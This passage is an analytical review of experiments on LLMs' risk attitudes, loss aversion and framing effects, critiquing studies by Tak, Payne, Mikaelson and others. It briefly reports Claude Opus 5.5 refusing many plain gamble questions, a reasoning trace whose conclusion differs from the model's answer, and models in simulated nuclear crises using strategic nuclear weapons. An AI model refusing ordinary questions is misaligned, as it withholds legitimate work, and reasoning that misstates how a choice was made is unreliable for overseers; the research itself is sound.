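Two later experiments used different gambles. In the first, *The psychophysics of affect in large language models* (Marks and Vollberg, 2026) had nine models choose between a sure amount and an even-chance gamble, with amounts from £0.20 to £12. Some gambles mixed a gain with a loss, so the loss-aversion coefficient λ could be estimated. It ranged from 0.88 to 1.59 across the models, well below the human median of 2.25 reported in 1992.

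Five models followed expected value closely: Kimi K2.5, Gemini 3 Flash, Grok 4.3, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5 nano. They took the gamble at least 94% of the time when it had the higher expected value and at most 10% of the time when it had the lower. Other models' choices depended less on expected value. Llama 4 Maverick took the gamble 32% of the time in the first case and 23% in the second.

When the two options had equal expected values, eight of the nine models chose the gamble over the sure option less than 40% of the time. Models that follow expected value closely may therefore still have some caution that shows only when the expected values are tied. Marks and Vollberg did not compare the same model with and without reasoning, so the low values of λ can't be attributed to reasoning.

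Mikaelson and colleagues included four models from mid-2026, with their default reasoning settings: GPT-5.6 Sol, Gemini 3.8 Flash, Grok 4.6 and Claude Opus 5. They varied the order of the options and the answer format, reworded the prompt in 37 ways, and tried 31 added sentences that should not affect a real preference. Swapping the order changed Opus 5's certainty equivalents by 0.95 tokens but had no effect on those of the other three models. Presenting the sure amounts together rather than separately changed Opus 5's certainty equivalents by 1.46 tokens. These results contradict the accompanying text, which calls Opus 5 the more stable model.

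Opus 5's certainty equivalent also depended on who would receive the tokens. It was 9.10 when the model chose for itself, 7.98 when it chose for a person and 9.48 when it chose for another AI. GPT-5.6 Sol's was 9.50 in all three cases.

This near-perfect neutrality did not hold for larger sums. When the gambles were in dollars, GPT-5.6 Sol was risk-neutral at an expected value of $10, but gave up about 8% of the expected value to avoid risk at $10 million. The share that Gemini 3.8 Flash and Opus 5 gave up rose from about 5% to 15% over the same range. The much smaller Qwen3-8B stayed close to neutral throughout, but it took every sure amount it was offered in another set of dollar gambles, where the lower prize was zero. A model's attitude to risk on a few lotteries may therefore be a poor guide to its attitude on others, which is also a reason for caution about Ge and colleagues' three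 pairs.

The gambles in this experiment all had even odds and no losses, so they don't test reflection or loss aversion. They do provide some evidence against a certainty effect. One option was always certain, so a model that gives certainty extra weight should have accepted a sure amount well below the gamble's expected value. In the token version, GPT-5.6 Sol, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Grok 4.6 generally did not accept such amounts.

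Claude Opus 5.5 is an exception to the trend towards expected value. It refused so many questions that Mikaelson and colleagues left it out of their main analysis. It refused up to a third of the time even on some gambles with no story attached. In a scenario about how much autonomy it should have, the order of the options affected whether it answered. It refused 89% of the time when the gamble came first and 1% when the sure option did.

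Older models more often passed up the option with the higher expected value, though usually not because they couldn't calculate it. Mikaelson and colleagues compared an older and a newer model from each of seven families, using 13 realistic scenarios and a token gamble with money attached. Two other language models classified the replies. For 11 of the 14 models, at least 93% of the replies that passed up the higher expected value stated an expected value, and that value was rarely wrong.

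In four of the families, the older model was more likely than its successor to let details of the scenario outweigh the numbers. Among GPT replies that chose the option with the higher expected value, the share that never discussed the scenario rose from 35% in GPT-4o to 93% in GPT-5.6. The written reasons may not have produced the choices, and the generations differ in more than their reasoning. But if the written reasons reflect how the models chose, the newer models differ mainly in treating the result of the calculation as decisive.

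## Loss aversion and choice axioms with thinking switched on and off

Ge and colleagues compared models with different weights, and none of their lotteries could measure loss aversion. *Sparks of Rationality*, by Tak and colleagues, does measure it and, for the Qwen3 models, compares the same weights with thinking on and off. With thinking on, Qwen3 weighed gains and losses about equally. Thinking didn't necessarily remove loss aversion, though, because several of the models that answered without thinking weren't coherently loss-averse to begin with.

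The experiments cover Qwen3 with 4 and 8 billion parameters, the Think and Instruct versions of Olmo-3-7B, and the 8B and 70B versions of Llama 3.1, which have no thinking mode. Only the Qwen3 comparison keeps the weights the same, so the Olmo comparison again mixes the effect of training with that of the written reasoning. Every model gave its most probable answer instead of sampling one.

### Accepting or rejecting a coin toss

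In the loss-aversion task, the model either accepts a coin toss that wins G dollars or loses L dollars, or rejects it and gets nothing. G and L are whole numbers from 5 to 14, which makes 100 gambles. Tak and colleagues used several wordings of the instructions and randomized the order of the two options.

They then fitted a logistic curve to the answers, of the form

P(accept) = 1 / (1 + e^−(b₀ + b_G × G + b_L × L)).

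Here b_G measures how much an extra dollar of gain raises the odds of acceptance, and b_L measures the effect of an extra dollar of loss, which should be negative. The loss-aversion coefficient is λ = −b_L / b_G.

As an invented example, suppose b₀ = 0, b_G = 0.8 and b_L = −1.6. Then λ is 2, and the model is equally likely to accept or reject a gamble with a possible loss of $6 and a possible gain of $12. If the possible loss stays at $6, the model would accept the gamble 17% of the time when the possible gain is $10 and 83% of the time when it is $14.

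The constant b₀ also affects which gambles the model accepts. If b₀ = −2.4, b_G = 0.8 and b_L = −0.8 (again invented), λ is 1, but the gain must exceed the loss by $3 before the model is as likely to accept as to reject. Tak and colleagues call this kind of extra amount an "entry fee". A model with a λ of 1 can still turn down favourable gambles, so the curve describes a risk-neutral chooser only if b₀ is close to zero as well.

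This λ measures how many dollars won offset one dollar lost, so the comparable human figure is the ratio of about two to one that Tversky and Kahneman observed, not their fitted λ of 2.25.

A person who demanded two dollars of gain for each dollar of loss would clearly accept only 6 of the 100 gambles. An expected-value maximiser would accept 45, reject 45 and be indifferent to the 10 in which the gain equals the loss, so the task easily separates the two. It can't measure very strong loss aversion, because anyone with a λ above 2.8 and no entry fee would reject every gamble.

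The Qwen3 models had a λ of about 1 with thinking on, and Tak and colleagues see little evidence of classical loss aversion in them. The grid of gambles is fine enough to make this result informative, because a model that accepts every favourable gamble and rejects every unfavourable one must have a λ between 0.93 and 1.08 if b₀ is zero.

### Flat curves without thinking

The fitted coefficients were unstable in several of the models that answered without thinking. Sometimes b_L was positive, meaning that a larger possible loss made the model more likely to accept, which no attitude to losses explains. Tak and colleagues conclude that these models failed to represent the structure of the task and that their coefficients don't describe meaningful preferences.

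An unstable fit can still produce a λ that looks human. Take b₀ = 0.2, b_G = 0.01 and b_L = −0.03, again invented. λ is then 3, which suggests stronger loss aversion than most people have. But this model hardly responds to the amounts, accepting the worst gamble on the grid (win $5, lose $14) 46% of the time and the best one (win $14, lose $5) 55% of the time. If b_L were +0.03 instead, λ would be −3, but the amounts would still matter little, and the model would accept every gamble on the grid between 60% and 68% of the time.

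A model that chooses mostly by the options' position would produce curves like this. Because the order is random, a model that always picks the first option accepts about half the gambles, whatever the stakes. Tak and colleagues found that on a different task, a choice between two urns, Olmo-3-7B-Instruct seemed indifferent but was largely choosing by the order in which the urns appeared.

For models with incoherent baselines, thinking makes choices start to depend on the stakes. It doesn't lower λ from a human level to 1, because these models had no stable λ to lower. To show that reasoning removes loss aversion, an experiment would need a model that, without thinking, reliably turns down favourable gambles unless the gain is well above the loss. Its acceptance curve would already be steep, and thinking would shift it to the point where the gain equals the loss. A flat curve becoming steep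 is a different change, even if both end at a λ of 1.

### Was there any loss aversion to remove?

Some chat models without reasoning training seem to be loss-averse. Jia, Yuan and colleagues (2024), in *Decision-Making Behavior Evaluation Framework for LLMs under Uncertain Context*, tested ChatGPT-4.0-Turbo, Claude-3-Opus and Gemini-1.0-pro. They used multiple-choice lists, in which paired options change step by step, and inferred each model's preferences from the point where it switched options. The models were generally risk-averse and loss-averse and tended to overweight small probabilities, as people do, but the strength of these tendencies differed significantly between models.

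Other estimates from the same generation only partly agree. Ross and colleagues found that GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo were less loss-averse than people, which is compatible with Jia and colleagues' result if the true value lies between 1 and the human level. In Bini and colleagues' test, Claude 3 Opus usually gave the loss-averse answer and GPT-4 never did. Whether GPT-4 appears loss-averse may therefore depend on the question and the release. These models are better suited than the small open ones to testing whether reasoning removes loss aversion, but none of the three experiments switched a thinking mode on and off.

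The fitted parameters may also be unreliable. *Rethinking Prospect Theory for LLMs* (2025) reports that behaviour resembling prospect theory appears only in sufficiently large models. When the prompts expressed uncertainty in words instead of numbers, the fitted prospect-theory parameters were no longer stable or interpretable. The models ranked the verbal expressions consistently from less to more probable, but the probabilities they assigned differed greatly between models.

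A researcher could easily mistake such differences for loss aversion. Suppose a gamble will "probably" win $100 and otherwise lose $150. If a model treats "probably" as 55%, the gamble loses $12.50 on average, and the model turns it down even though it weighs gains and losses equally. A researcher who assumes that "probably" means 70% sees the model reject a gamble worth +$25 and infers a λ above 1.56. *Sparks of Rationality* avoids this problem by using coin tosses with stated odds.

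### The switch at equal expected value

In another task from Tak and colleagues, the model chooses between a sure $10, $20, $50 or $100 and a gamble that pays either a larger prize or nothing. The chance of winning ranges from 30% to 70%, excluding 50%, and the gamble's expected value is within 15% of the sure amount. For example, with a sure $20 and a 40% chance of winning, the prize might be $45 (an expected value of $18) or $55 (an expected value of $22). The prompt contains no instruction to maximise winnings.

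With thinking on, the models mostly took the sure amount when the gamble's expected value was lower and mostly gambled when it was higher, with a sharp change around the point where the two were equal. Without thinking, the share of gambles often barely changed with expected value, much as in the coin-toss task. Tak and colleagues also fitted a utility curve to the choices. In thinking mode, its exponent was typically close to 1, so a model valued $100 about twice as much as $50.

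People would choose very differently on these gambles. Under Tversky and Kahneman's median parameters, a typical person needs the gamble's expected value to be about 10% above the sure amount when the chance of winning is 30%, and about 43% above it when the chance is 70%. Since no gamble in the task was more than about 15% better than the sure amount, that person would turn down every 70% gamble. A model that switches sharply at equal expected value can have little, if any, probability weighting of this kind.

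It also suggests that any certainty effect is small. One option was always certain, so a model that gave certainty much extra weight would have started gambling only once the gamble was clearly better. The task could miss a small premium for certainty, because the closest gambles were 5% better or worse than the sure amount. And since the task included no probabilities below 30%, it can't show whether thinking also corrects the overweighting of small probabilities that Jia and colleagues observed.

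### How the four axioms are tested

Tak and colleagues also scored the models on four axioms of expected utility theory. Thinking consistently raised compliance, but the importance of this result depends on the criteria for passing.

- **Completeness** requires that a chooser can compare any two options. The model answers the same question twice with the options swapped, for example $100 today against $105 tomorrow. It fails if it declines to compare them or if its choice changes with the order.
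- **Transitivity** requires that someone who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. The model answers all three pairwise questions about three options, and fails if its answers form a cycle.
- **Continuity** requires that some mixture of a better and a worse outcome be exactly as good as an outcome between them. The model chooses between a sure $20 and a gamble on $30 or $10, while the chance of $30 rises from 0% to 100% in steps of 5 points. It should switch to the gamble once and not switch back.
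- **Independence** requires that mixing both options with the same third lottery leave the preference unchanged. The model fails if its preference reverses after the mixing.

The completeness test is largely a test of position bias. A model that always picks the first option fails it because its choice changes whenever the order does. If the improvement with thinking holds for this axiom considered separately, it is further evidence that trained reasoning reduces position bias. Prompted reasoning, by contrast, mostly increased it in Buchanan and Foster's models.

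Transitivity is easier to satisfy by accident. Three pairwise choices can come out in eight ways, and only two of them form a cycle, so a model that chooses at random passes 75% of the time. One printed example compares telling a lie that saves a life, telling the truth when it leads to a death, and staying silent when that leads to a death. With the options in the printed order, a model passes if it always picks A or always picks B.

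The continuity test is harder to pass for a model that answers erratically, because every stray answer adds extra switches. But the test would miss the violation most relevant to the certainty effect. A chooser who refuses any risk would take a sure $20 over even a 95% chance of $30, and would switch only at 100%, when the gamble becomes a sure $30. This chooser would pass because they switched only once, even though they would find no risky mixture as good as the sure $20.

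### An independence item that can't show the Allais pattern

One printed independence item offers these two lotteries:

- Option A gives a 67% chance of $30 and a 33% chance of $10.
- Option B gives a 67% chance of $20 and a 33% chance of $10.

The unmixed choice is between $30 and $20, and the item mixes both options with the same 33% chance of $10. Anyone who wants more money picks the $30 option before and after the mixing. This includes the typical person in prospect theory, because the $30 and $20 prizes have the same probability and so get the same decision weight. The item therefore detects confusion, but a model that passes it may still have a strong certainty effect.

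Kahneman and Tversky's problem with 4,000 and 3,000 is a real test of whether a preference stays the same after the mixing. One option has the larger prize and the other has the better odds, so a chooser can reasonably prefer either. If the other items are like the printed one, higher independence scores show only that thinking prevents simple errors.

The prompts for continuity and independence also include an instruction to maximise monetary gain. Tak and colleagues added this because both tests need outcomes that the model ranks in a known order. A model can therefore pass by following the instruction, so a pass is weak evidence of what it would prefer without one. Most of the prompts for the other two axioms contain no such goal, and neither do the gambles against a sure amount. Those gambles are therefore the better evidence on certainty, even though they were not designed to test an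 axiom.

Some of the reasoning traces (the text a model writes in thinking mode) are less orderly than the scores suggest. When Qwen3-8B had to choose between $20 and $30, it kept returning in its reasoning to the point that an AI cannot receive money, and concluded that it should answer "Indifferent". But the model answered B, the $30. This is a single example, but it shows that the visible reasoning doesn't always determine the choice, even when the choice is right.

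### Where thinking did not help

Thinking did not bring the models close to the rational benchmark on every task. One exception was ambiguity aversion, a preference for known odds over unknown ones. The model chooses between an urn with 25 red and 25 black balls and an urn with 50 red and black balls in unknown proportions, and it wins the same prize, such as $30, if it draws a red ball from the urn it chose. Most of the models chose the known urn almost every time, much more often than people typically do.

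That may still be consistent with maximising expected value. Given no information about the second urn, a model can treat red and black as equally likely, which makes both bets worth $15. As in the disease problem, the options are tied and something else has to settle the choice. Because the models always gave their most probable answer, even a slight preference for the known urn could have settled nearly every choice. Raising the prize for the unknown urn to $33 would test how strong the preference is, since a model with only a slight preference would switch.

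Preferring the known urn when red wins does not by itself violate expected utility theory, since the model's choice may reflect an estimate that the other urn contains fewer red balls. It violates the theory only if the model also prefers the known urn when black wins. GPT-4 showed this kind of inconsistency in the two-part urn problem that Nobandegani and colleagues gave it.

The other major exception concerns prices. People usually ask for more money to sell an item than they would pay to buy it, a pattern called the endowment effect. Loss aversion is a common explanation, because selling means giving up something one already has. A chooser with a λ of 1 should therefore name about the same price in both roles. Tak and colleagues asked models to price small items such as a mug, a notebook and an umbrella, and every model they tested gave a lower price as a seller than as a buyer. With thinking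 on, Qwen3-4B gave an average selling price of $5.17 and an average buying price of $7.89.

Tak and colleagues suspected that the model might treat selling as getting rid of something. To check, they told it in one version that it had bought the item and now wanted to get rid of it, and in another that the item was an unexpected gift that someone else wanted to buy. The average selling price was $3.84 in the first version and $4.13 in the second. The small difference fits their suspicion, but both prices remained far below the buying price. They suggest, without having tested it, that training to be helpful may make models default to a "fair" price instead of looking after their own interests.

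With thinking on, Qwen3-4B also seemed to require less compensation for longer delays, the reverse of ordinary impatience. The larger Qwen3-8B showed the expected pattern whether thinking was on or off.

These tasks all leave out a number that an expected-value calculation would need. The prompts don't give the odds for the second urn, the value of a mug or the interest rate. Thinking may help mainly when the prompt gives every number the model needs for the calculation.

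But missing numbers can't be the whole explanation, because models can also give inconsistent answers about gambles with stated odds. The four models in *llms choose the safer gamble yet price the riskier one* (Claude Opus 4.7, DeepSeek V4-Pro, Gemini 3 Flash Preview and GPT-5.5) often chose one gamble but put a higher value on the other, even at their highest reasoning settings. The original human studies of this effect, from the 1970s, typically paired gambles with similar expected values. If the post's 28 pairs also have similar expected values, calculating them again gives the models little reason to prefer either gamble, and the answer may depend on whether the question asks for a choice or a price.

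### When a prompt asks for fear

Prompts can also easily shift models away from their default of following expected value. Tak and colleagues told models to pretend to be a person feeling a particular emotion, and gave examples of what such a person might say. When playing a fearful person, Qwen3-4B rejected nearly all the coin tosses. Even when the fear was only mild, it almost never chose a gamble over a sure amount.

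The reasoning shows how this can happen without any loss of arithmetic ability. In one trace, the model described its task as playing a frightened person, then reasoned about what such a person would choose, so it was working towards a different goal. Fear is supposed to shift people's preferences without anyone asking them to change, so the prompt is closer to a role instruction than to an emotion.

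A second method changes the model's internal activity directly, by adding a pattern associated with fear to its hidden states. The effect was milder, with Qwen3-4B's λ rising from about 1 to about 1.5 as the added pattern became stronger. It was similar when Tak and colleagues changed the hidden states only during the thinking. They take this to mean that much of the influence on the choice passes through the reasoning. That seems right, although the written reasoning may not carry the influence, because the model can also draw on the altered hidden states from the thinking when it writes its answer.

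## Military, sporting and business stories told as gains or losses

Most of the choices described so far came with bare numbers or a few lines of story. In 2025 Kenneth Payne, of King's College London, gave models fuller stories in which they led a country, a company or a team facing either a threat or an opportunity. The models' choices often shifted between the two versions of a story, and switching on thinking made little difference. But the two versions usually describe different situations, so most of these shifts can't be called framing effects in the strict sense.

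### Three options with the same expected value

Payne tested GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro, the reasoning-trained o3, and Claude Sonnet 4 with thinking off and on, which he counts as two models. Three stories were civilian and described a company considering a merger, a professional changing career, and a coach in the last two minutes of a championship game. The others were geopolitical and described a naval crisis, a border dispute, which was also presented in French, and a quarrel over a trade route. Each model answered each version 25 times.

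Every story offered the same three options:

- The safe option gains 0.5 points for certain.
- The middle option has a 50% chance of 1 point.
- The risky option has a 25% chance of 2 points.

Depending on the story, the points stand for market share, career advancement, the score of the game or control of territory. In the loss versions of the civilian stories, the options prevent a decline of the same size. Each option averages 0.5 points, and the options differ only in variance, which is 0, 0.25 and 0.75 respectively. Payne gives the last variance as 0.375, but the ranking is the same.

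The risk score rises by one point from the safe option to the middle one, and by another point to the risky one. Payne's framing effect is the average score in the loss version minus the average in the gain version, so it can range from −2 to +2. A positive value means that the model took more risk when facing a loss, as prospect theory predicts for people. GPT-4o's effect in the championship story was +1.84. For example, GPT-4o could have chosen the safe option in all 25 gain answers, then the risky option 21 times and the middle one 4 times in the loss answers. If the safe option scores 0, the gain average is 0 and the loss average is (21 × 2 + 4 × 1) / 25 = 1.84.

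The five models together chose the risky option 85.6% of the time in the loss version of the championship story. Even the smallest framing effect in that story, Gemini's, was +1.4. Payne writes in the abstract that military stories produce far larger framing effects than civilian ones, but that is true only if the championship story is left out.

The effect was reversed in the career story, where every model took more risk in the gain version than in the loss version. The effect was −0.37 in GPT-4o and −0.52 in Gemini.

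### Claude with thinking off and on

The two versions of Claude Sonnet 4 provide the only matched test of reasoning.

| Story | Framing effect, thinking off | Framing effect, thinking on |
|---|---|---|
| Championship | +1.80 | +1.68 |
| Border dispute | +0.64 | +0.56 |
| Merger | +0.08 | −0.24 |

Payne sees no systematic difference between models that think and models that don't. In the merger story, o3 and Claude without thinking showed the same effect (+0.08), while Claude with thinking was closer to GPT-4o (−0.20).

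With 25 answers per version, though, the experiment could easily miss a moderate effect of thinking. The two border results differ by only two steps in 25 answers. Suppose that Claude without thinking took the middle option in 10% of gain answers and 74% of loss answers, and otherwise chose the safe option. This would give +0.64, and the change due to thinking would have a margin of error of about ±0.3, so thinking could have halved the effect and still produced these numbers. The championship result is clearer because both values are close to the maximum, so thinking left nearly all of that shift in place.

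Payne also suggests that, in military stories, thinking reinforces Claude's tendency to take risks when it is losing. The border results don't support this, since the effect was slightly smaller with thinking on.

Even with thinking off, Claude probably reasoned in its reply before naming a decision. Payne analysed the models' written reasons for their decisions, and the replies he prints from GPT-4o, o3 and Gemini all give the reasons first and the decision last. If Claude did the same, the comparison is between reasoning only in the visible reply and reasoning both before and during it. We could then infer little from it about models that name their choice immediately, as those tested by Chandramouli and Gernand did.

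### A tied game and a 15-point deficit

In the gain version of the championship story, the score is tied with two minutes left, while in the loss version the team is 15 points behind. A coach who takes more risk in the loss version is responding to the actual score rather than to how the game is described.

Trailing teams have a good reason to gamble. Skinner (2011), in *Scoring Strategies for the Underdog*, considers a basketball team that makes half of its two-point shots and a third of its three-point shots. Both shots average one point, but three-pointers have twice the variance. The team should shoot threes when it expects to finish behind and twos when it expects to win.

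The last shot of a basketball game shows why. Suppose a team makes half its two-pointers and a third of its three-pointers, so both shots average one point, and each team is equally likely to win in overtime. If the score is tied, trying a two-pointer gives the team a 75% chance of winning and trying a three-pointer gives it 67%. If the team is two points behind, the two-pointer gives it a 25% chance and the three-pointer 33%, so the better shot depends on the score.

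A trailing team can even be right to choose the shot that scores fewer points on average. In another of Skinner's examples, the team makes 30% of its threes, and its opponent makes 55% of its twos. Shooting threes lowers the team's expected points by a tenth, but it is still the better strategy once the deficit passes about 0.39 points per remaining possession, or roughly four points with ten possessions left.

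Payne's options work the same way when the score is tied. If nothing else happened before the game ended, the safe option would win the title for certain. Under the same overtime rule, the middle option would win it 75% of the time and the risky one 62.5%.

A team that is 15 points down can't come back under the stated numbers, because the best possible result is that the opponent fails to score two more points. GPT-4o relied on the descriptions instead, arguing that controlling the tempo was unlikely to change the outcome and that the all-out offensive was the only realistic way to make a difference. A coach who reasoned like this when trailing and played safe when tied would not be making a mistake, but would still have a framing effect of +2, the highest possible.

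People also take more risk when a safe choice can't give them what they need. *Keep your budget together!* describes two experiments that varied both need and wording. In one, people chose between investment programmes to pay off an imagined debt, and they took more risk when the safer programmes could not cover it. The framing effect was stronger when the debt was large and disappeared when it was small. In the other, people had to reach a set number of points, and they gambled more often when the target was higher. The higher target weakened the framing effect because it increased gambling more under gain wording than under loss wording. Payne's championship story changes need and wording together, so it can't show how much of its large effect comes from each.

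### The same check on the other stories

*A systematic review of risky-choice framing effects* (Kühberger, 2023) distinguishes equivalency framing, such as the two wordings of the disease problem, from emphasis framing, which stresses different sides of an issue. For example, a politician can present aid to the poor as a humanitarian act or as a government expense. Invariance applies only to equivalency framing, because someone who hears different reasons may sensibly give a different answer.

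By that standard, none of Payne's stories has two equivalent versions:

| Story | Gain version | Loss version |
|---|---|---|
| Championship | The game is tied | The team trails by 15 points |
| Merger | The company can expand its market share | The company is losing market share and will lose more unless it acts |
| Career | New fields offer room for growth | Layoffs are widespread and the person's field is becoming obsolete |
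| Naval crisis, border dispute | State A can strengthen its hold on disputed territory | State B holds territory that belongs to State A, which may lose it for good |
| Trade route | State A can extend its influence over regional trade | State A is losing access to routes it depends on |

The difference in facts could explain why the career story reversed the usual pattern. In the loss version, someone whose industry is laying people off is offered a guaranteed job in a stable field as the safe option. In the gain version, the person seems secure, so a failed start-up would do less damage. It is sensible to take the safe job in the first case and gamble in the second. Payne attributes the variation between stories to the associations of each setting's language. Those associations may contribute, but the facts alone could push models towards risk in the championship story and away from it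 in the career story.

The merger is harder to judge because the loss version doesn't state how much market share the company would lose if it did nothing, so preventing half a point of decline might save the company or hardly matter. The next section covers other experiments that gave managerial decisions to models with larger reasoning budgets.

The gain and loss versions are closest to equivalent in the geopolitical stories. Both versions open with the same account of what State B has done and describe the options as ways of securing or gaining points of control, so no option mentions a loss. They differ in a paragraph about State A's position and in small details of the options. In the border dispute, that paragraph describes either an occupation of State A's rightful territory or a chance to use State B's aggression to extend control. A leader could use more force to defend territory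 than to expand it without being inconsistent.

The points in the border dispute also fit the descriptions poorly. Negotiation recovers half of the disputed territory and counts as 0.5 points. The full military operation would secure all of it but counts as 2 points instead of 1. In the descriptions, escalation offers a 25% chance of the whole territory, which is worth only half as much on average as the certain half from negotiation. This may be one reason why models escalated only once in over 700 decisions in the English stories. Payne attributes their restraint to diplomatic language, which he thinks leads models to act as responsible leaders.

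Facing a loss didn't always increase risk-taking in these stories. In the trade dispute, the models together chose the safe option 88.0% of the time in the loss version and 82.1% in the gain version. Gemini's framing effect in that story was −0.36.

The French border dispute is a better test of wording in one respect, because it translates the English version without changing the facts. Models escalated in 6.4% of the French loss answers and 3.3% of the gain answers, or about eight and four answers respectively. Payne takes the increase as evidence that language matters. With only one translation, it's impossible to tell whether the cause was French itself or the particular words used.

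A stricter experiment could follow the mirrored scenarios of Chandramouli and Gernand. Suppose State B occupies twelve towns. In one version, negotiation would certainly free six towns, while force would have an even chance of freeing all twelve or none. In the other, negotiation would certainly leave six towns occupied, while force would have an even chance of leaving none or all twelve occupied. Each version could appear in both a story about defence and one about expansion, which would separate the effect of the wording from the effect of the situation.

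### Why o3's calculations did not settle its choices

Payne had Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o check whether the written reasons included expected-value calculations. The two largely agreed. They found calculations in about 80% of the career replies, just over 70% of the merger replies and about half of the championship replies, but in only 20% to 35% of the replies to each geopolitical story.

o3 was the exception, calculating expected values correctly in about 85% of its military decisions. If each model contributed equally to the averages, the other four did so in only about one military reply in seven. Yet o3 also took more risk in the loss versions of the naval crisis and the border dispute. Payne concludes that the story overrode its mathematical understanding.

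The calculation gives 0.5 for all three options, so it produced no best option for the model to override. As in the disease problem, the model has to break the tie by some other standard, which isn't necessarily an error.

Two of o3's printed replies show how the story can supply that standard. In a loss version, o3 finds the tie and chooses to match State B's forces, because negotiating would permanently give up half the area and reward the incursion. In the other reply, o3's stated objective is to gain more control over a disputed area. It finds the same tie but negotiates, because that option guarantees a gain without risking a wider conflict. The arithmetic is the same in both replies, and o3 breaks the tie with reasons drawn from the situation described. Payne chose these replies as illustrations, so they don't show how often o3 reasoned this way.

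Payne also reports that formal calculation is associated with weaker framing effects overall. The comparison between stories gives only mixed support for this. Models calculated more often in the championship story than in the military ones, but framing effects were much larger in the championship story. A better comparison would use one model and one story, and check whether the framing effect was smaller in replies that included the calculation.

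Payne's stories can't show whether a model would follow arithmetic over a story, because none of their options had a higher expected value than the others. If the middle option paid 1.2 points instead of 1, its expected value would be 0.6, and a model that maximised expected value would choose it in both versions. Raising the prize gradually would show how much expected value a model gives up to follow the story. Ge and colleagues found that reasoning-trained models usually choose the better option in lotteries without a story.

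### The same options written as symbols

Payne then removed the stories and gave GPT-4o and o3 the three options as probabilities of a change, Δ, from a starting state, s₀. The starting state was below zero in the loss version and zero in the gain version. When the prompt allowed indifference, o3 chose it in all 200 answers and GPT-4o in 196 of 200, although Payne reports 100% for both in the text. When the prompt required a single choice, both models took the certain option in every valid answer (199 from o3 and 200 from GPT-4o).

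The design table lists 400 mathematical decisions, but the factors in it multiply to 800 (two models, two versions of the problem, two starting states, two instructions and 50 runs of each combination). The results also total 800 attempts, so the 400 seems to be an error that doesn't affect the percentages.

Payne concludes that the models are perfectly rational in symbols and that their biases come from the language of the stories. The prompt itself rules out that inference, because it sets the value function as

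V(Δ) = Δ

and tells the model to find the action with the highest expected V. A linear value function means risk neutrality, so the three options must tie at 0.5. If the prompt had set V(Δ) = √Δ instead, the certain option would have been the only correct answer, with an expected value of V of 0.71 against 0.50 and 0.35. The models' indifference shows that they can calculate with a stated objective, and says nothing about which objective they would have chosen.

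The starting state has no effect on the answer either. The prompt already gives the outcomes as changes, and V depends only on the change, so the loss and gain versions are the same problem except for one irrelevant number. Moving from stories to symbols therefore removed the narrative, the factual differences between versions and the model's freedom to choose an objective. Removing any one of these could explain why the shift disappeared.

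The required choices are more informative because the options tie on the stated objective, so the models had to break the tie themselves. Both preferred certainty, and o3 called the risk-free option a natural tie-breaker. Marks and Vollberg found a similar preference in eight of nine models when expected values were equal. But Payne's prompt lists the certain option first, which may have made the models more likely to choose it.

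*GT-HarmBench* (2026), which tests models on two-player games, makes a smaller shift from story to numbers. It adds numerical payoffs to realistic stories based on the Prisoner's Dilemma and Chicken. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each player does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does, but both do better if they both cooperate than if they both betray. In Chicken, each player wants the other to give way. Averaged over 14 models, adding the payoffs raised the share of choices that matched a Nash equilibrium (an outcome from which neither player gains by changing their choice alone) by 7.7 percentage points and lowered the share that served the players' combined interest by 10.6 points. When 490 Prisoner's Dilemmas were presented as payoffs alone, the vast majority of the models chose the equilibrium.

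Adding payoffs leaves the rest of the story unchanged, so this is better evidence than Payne's that numbers themselves change how a model treats a situation. But the evidence concerns cooperation, and the payoffs may also have clarified stakes that the story had left vague.

### Equivalent advice questions and longer crises

No replication of Payne's experiment seems to have appeared, and Ge and colleagues mention it only in passing. In *Same Probabilities, Different Advice*, Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026) wrote 240 scenarios whose gain and loss versions are better matched than Payne's. The scenarios cover health, finance, education and careers, and legal or consumer rights, and each asks whether to take a consequential step, such as accepting a job opportunity. The gain version gives the chance of success, such as 80%, and the loss version gives the chance of not succeeding, in this case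 20%. Two people reviewed every pair to make sure nothing else differed.

Across seven models, the wording changed the recommendation in 32.4% of cases. The models could answer yes, no or uncertain, and only 0.6% of cases switched between yes and no. At least 92% of the changes were towards caution under loss wording, from uncertain to no or from yes to uncertain.

Loss wording can thus make models more cautious about a career move even when the facts stay the same, so the facts may not fully explain the reversal in Payne's career story. But Zhang and colleagues apply the loss wording to the risky step itself, which makes that step look worse. In Payne's story, the loss is instead what happens to the person's career without action, and every option helps to prevent it.

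Models that reason were not consistently steadier on these advice questions. The recommendation changed in 33.4% of cases for GPT-5 and 29.2% for the smaller, conversational GPT-4.1-mini. It changed most often for GPT-4o-mini (63.3%) and least often for Qwen3-VL-235B (21.6%), which wrote out long reasoning. These are different models, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of reasoning.

Putting the probabilities into a standard form worked much better. In a further test with repeated answers, it cut the rate of changed recommendations from 34.2% to 6.7%. This method is close to the translation into a common form that Tversky and Kahneman described. The drop suggests that much of the original effect came from how the probability was stated.

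Payne's follow-up, *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), is even further from a framing test. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played rival leaders in 21 simulated nuclear crises. On every turn, each model assessed the situation and predicted its opponent's move before choosing its own, so there was no condition without written reasoning. Some games had a deadline and others were open-ended.

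GPT-5.2 lost all of its open-ended games but won 75% of those with a deadline. It was mostly passive without a deadline, but when it faced defeat by a fixed date, it became willing to use strategic nuclear weapons. Claude's win rate fell from 100% in open-ended games to 33% in games with a deadline. Win rates also depend on the opponent, so they don't measure attitudes to risk alone.

A deadline changes the consequences of waiting, just as a 15-point deficit changes what playing safe can achieve. GPT-5.2 may therefore have been responding to its position in the game rather than to how that position was described. The games also show that the restraint seen in the 2025 stories is unreliable. In those stories, models making a single decision almost never escalated, and Payne called fears about escalation overly simplistic. In the later games, where opponents responded and the conflict continued,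 no model ever chose to accommodate its opponent or withdraw, and some games ended in strategic nuclear attack.

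## Framing and loss aversion under larger reasoning budgets

Payne compared Claude with thinking on and off, but didn't vary how much it thought. If reasoning corrects biased choices, more reasoning should correct them further. Kraishan (2026) tested this on six biases in *The Long Road to the Same Answer* and found no reliable improvement. The result is less relevant to risky choice than the names of the biases suggest, because the framing questions contain no gambles and the loss-aversion score counts any firm preference as a bias.

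### Thirty vignettes and a signed score

The questions come from a benchmark of 30,000 tests that Malberg, Poletukhin and colleagues (2024) introduced in *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs*. They wrote a template for each bias and had GPT-4o fill in the details of a manager's decision. Kraishan drew five items for each of six biases. Besides framing and loss aversion, these were:

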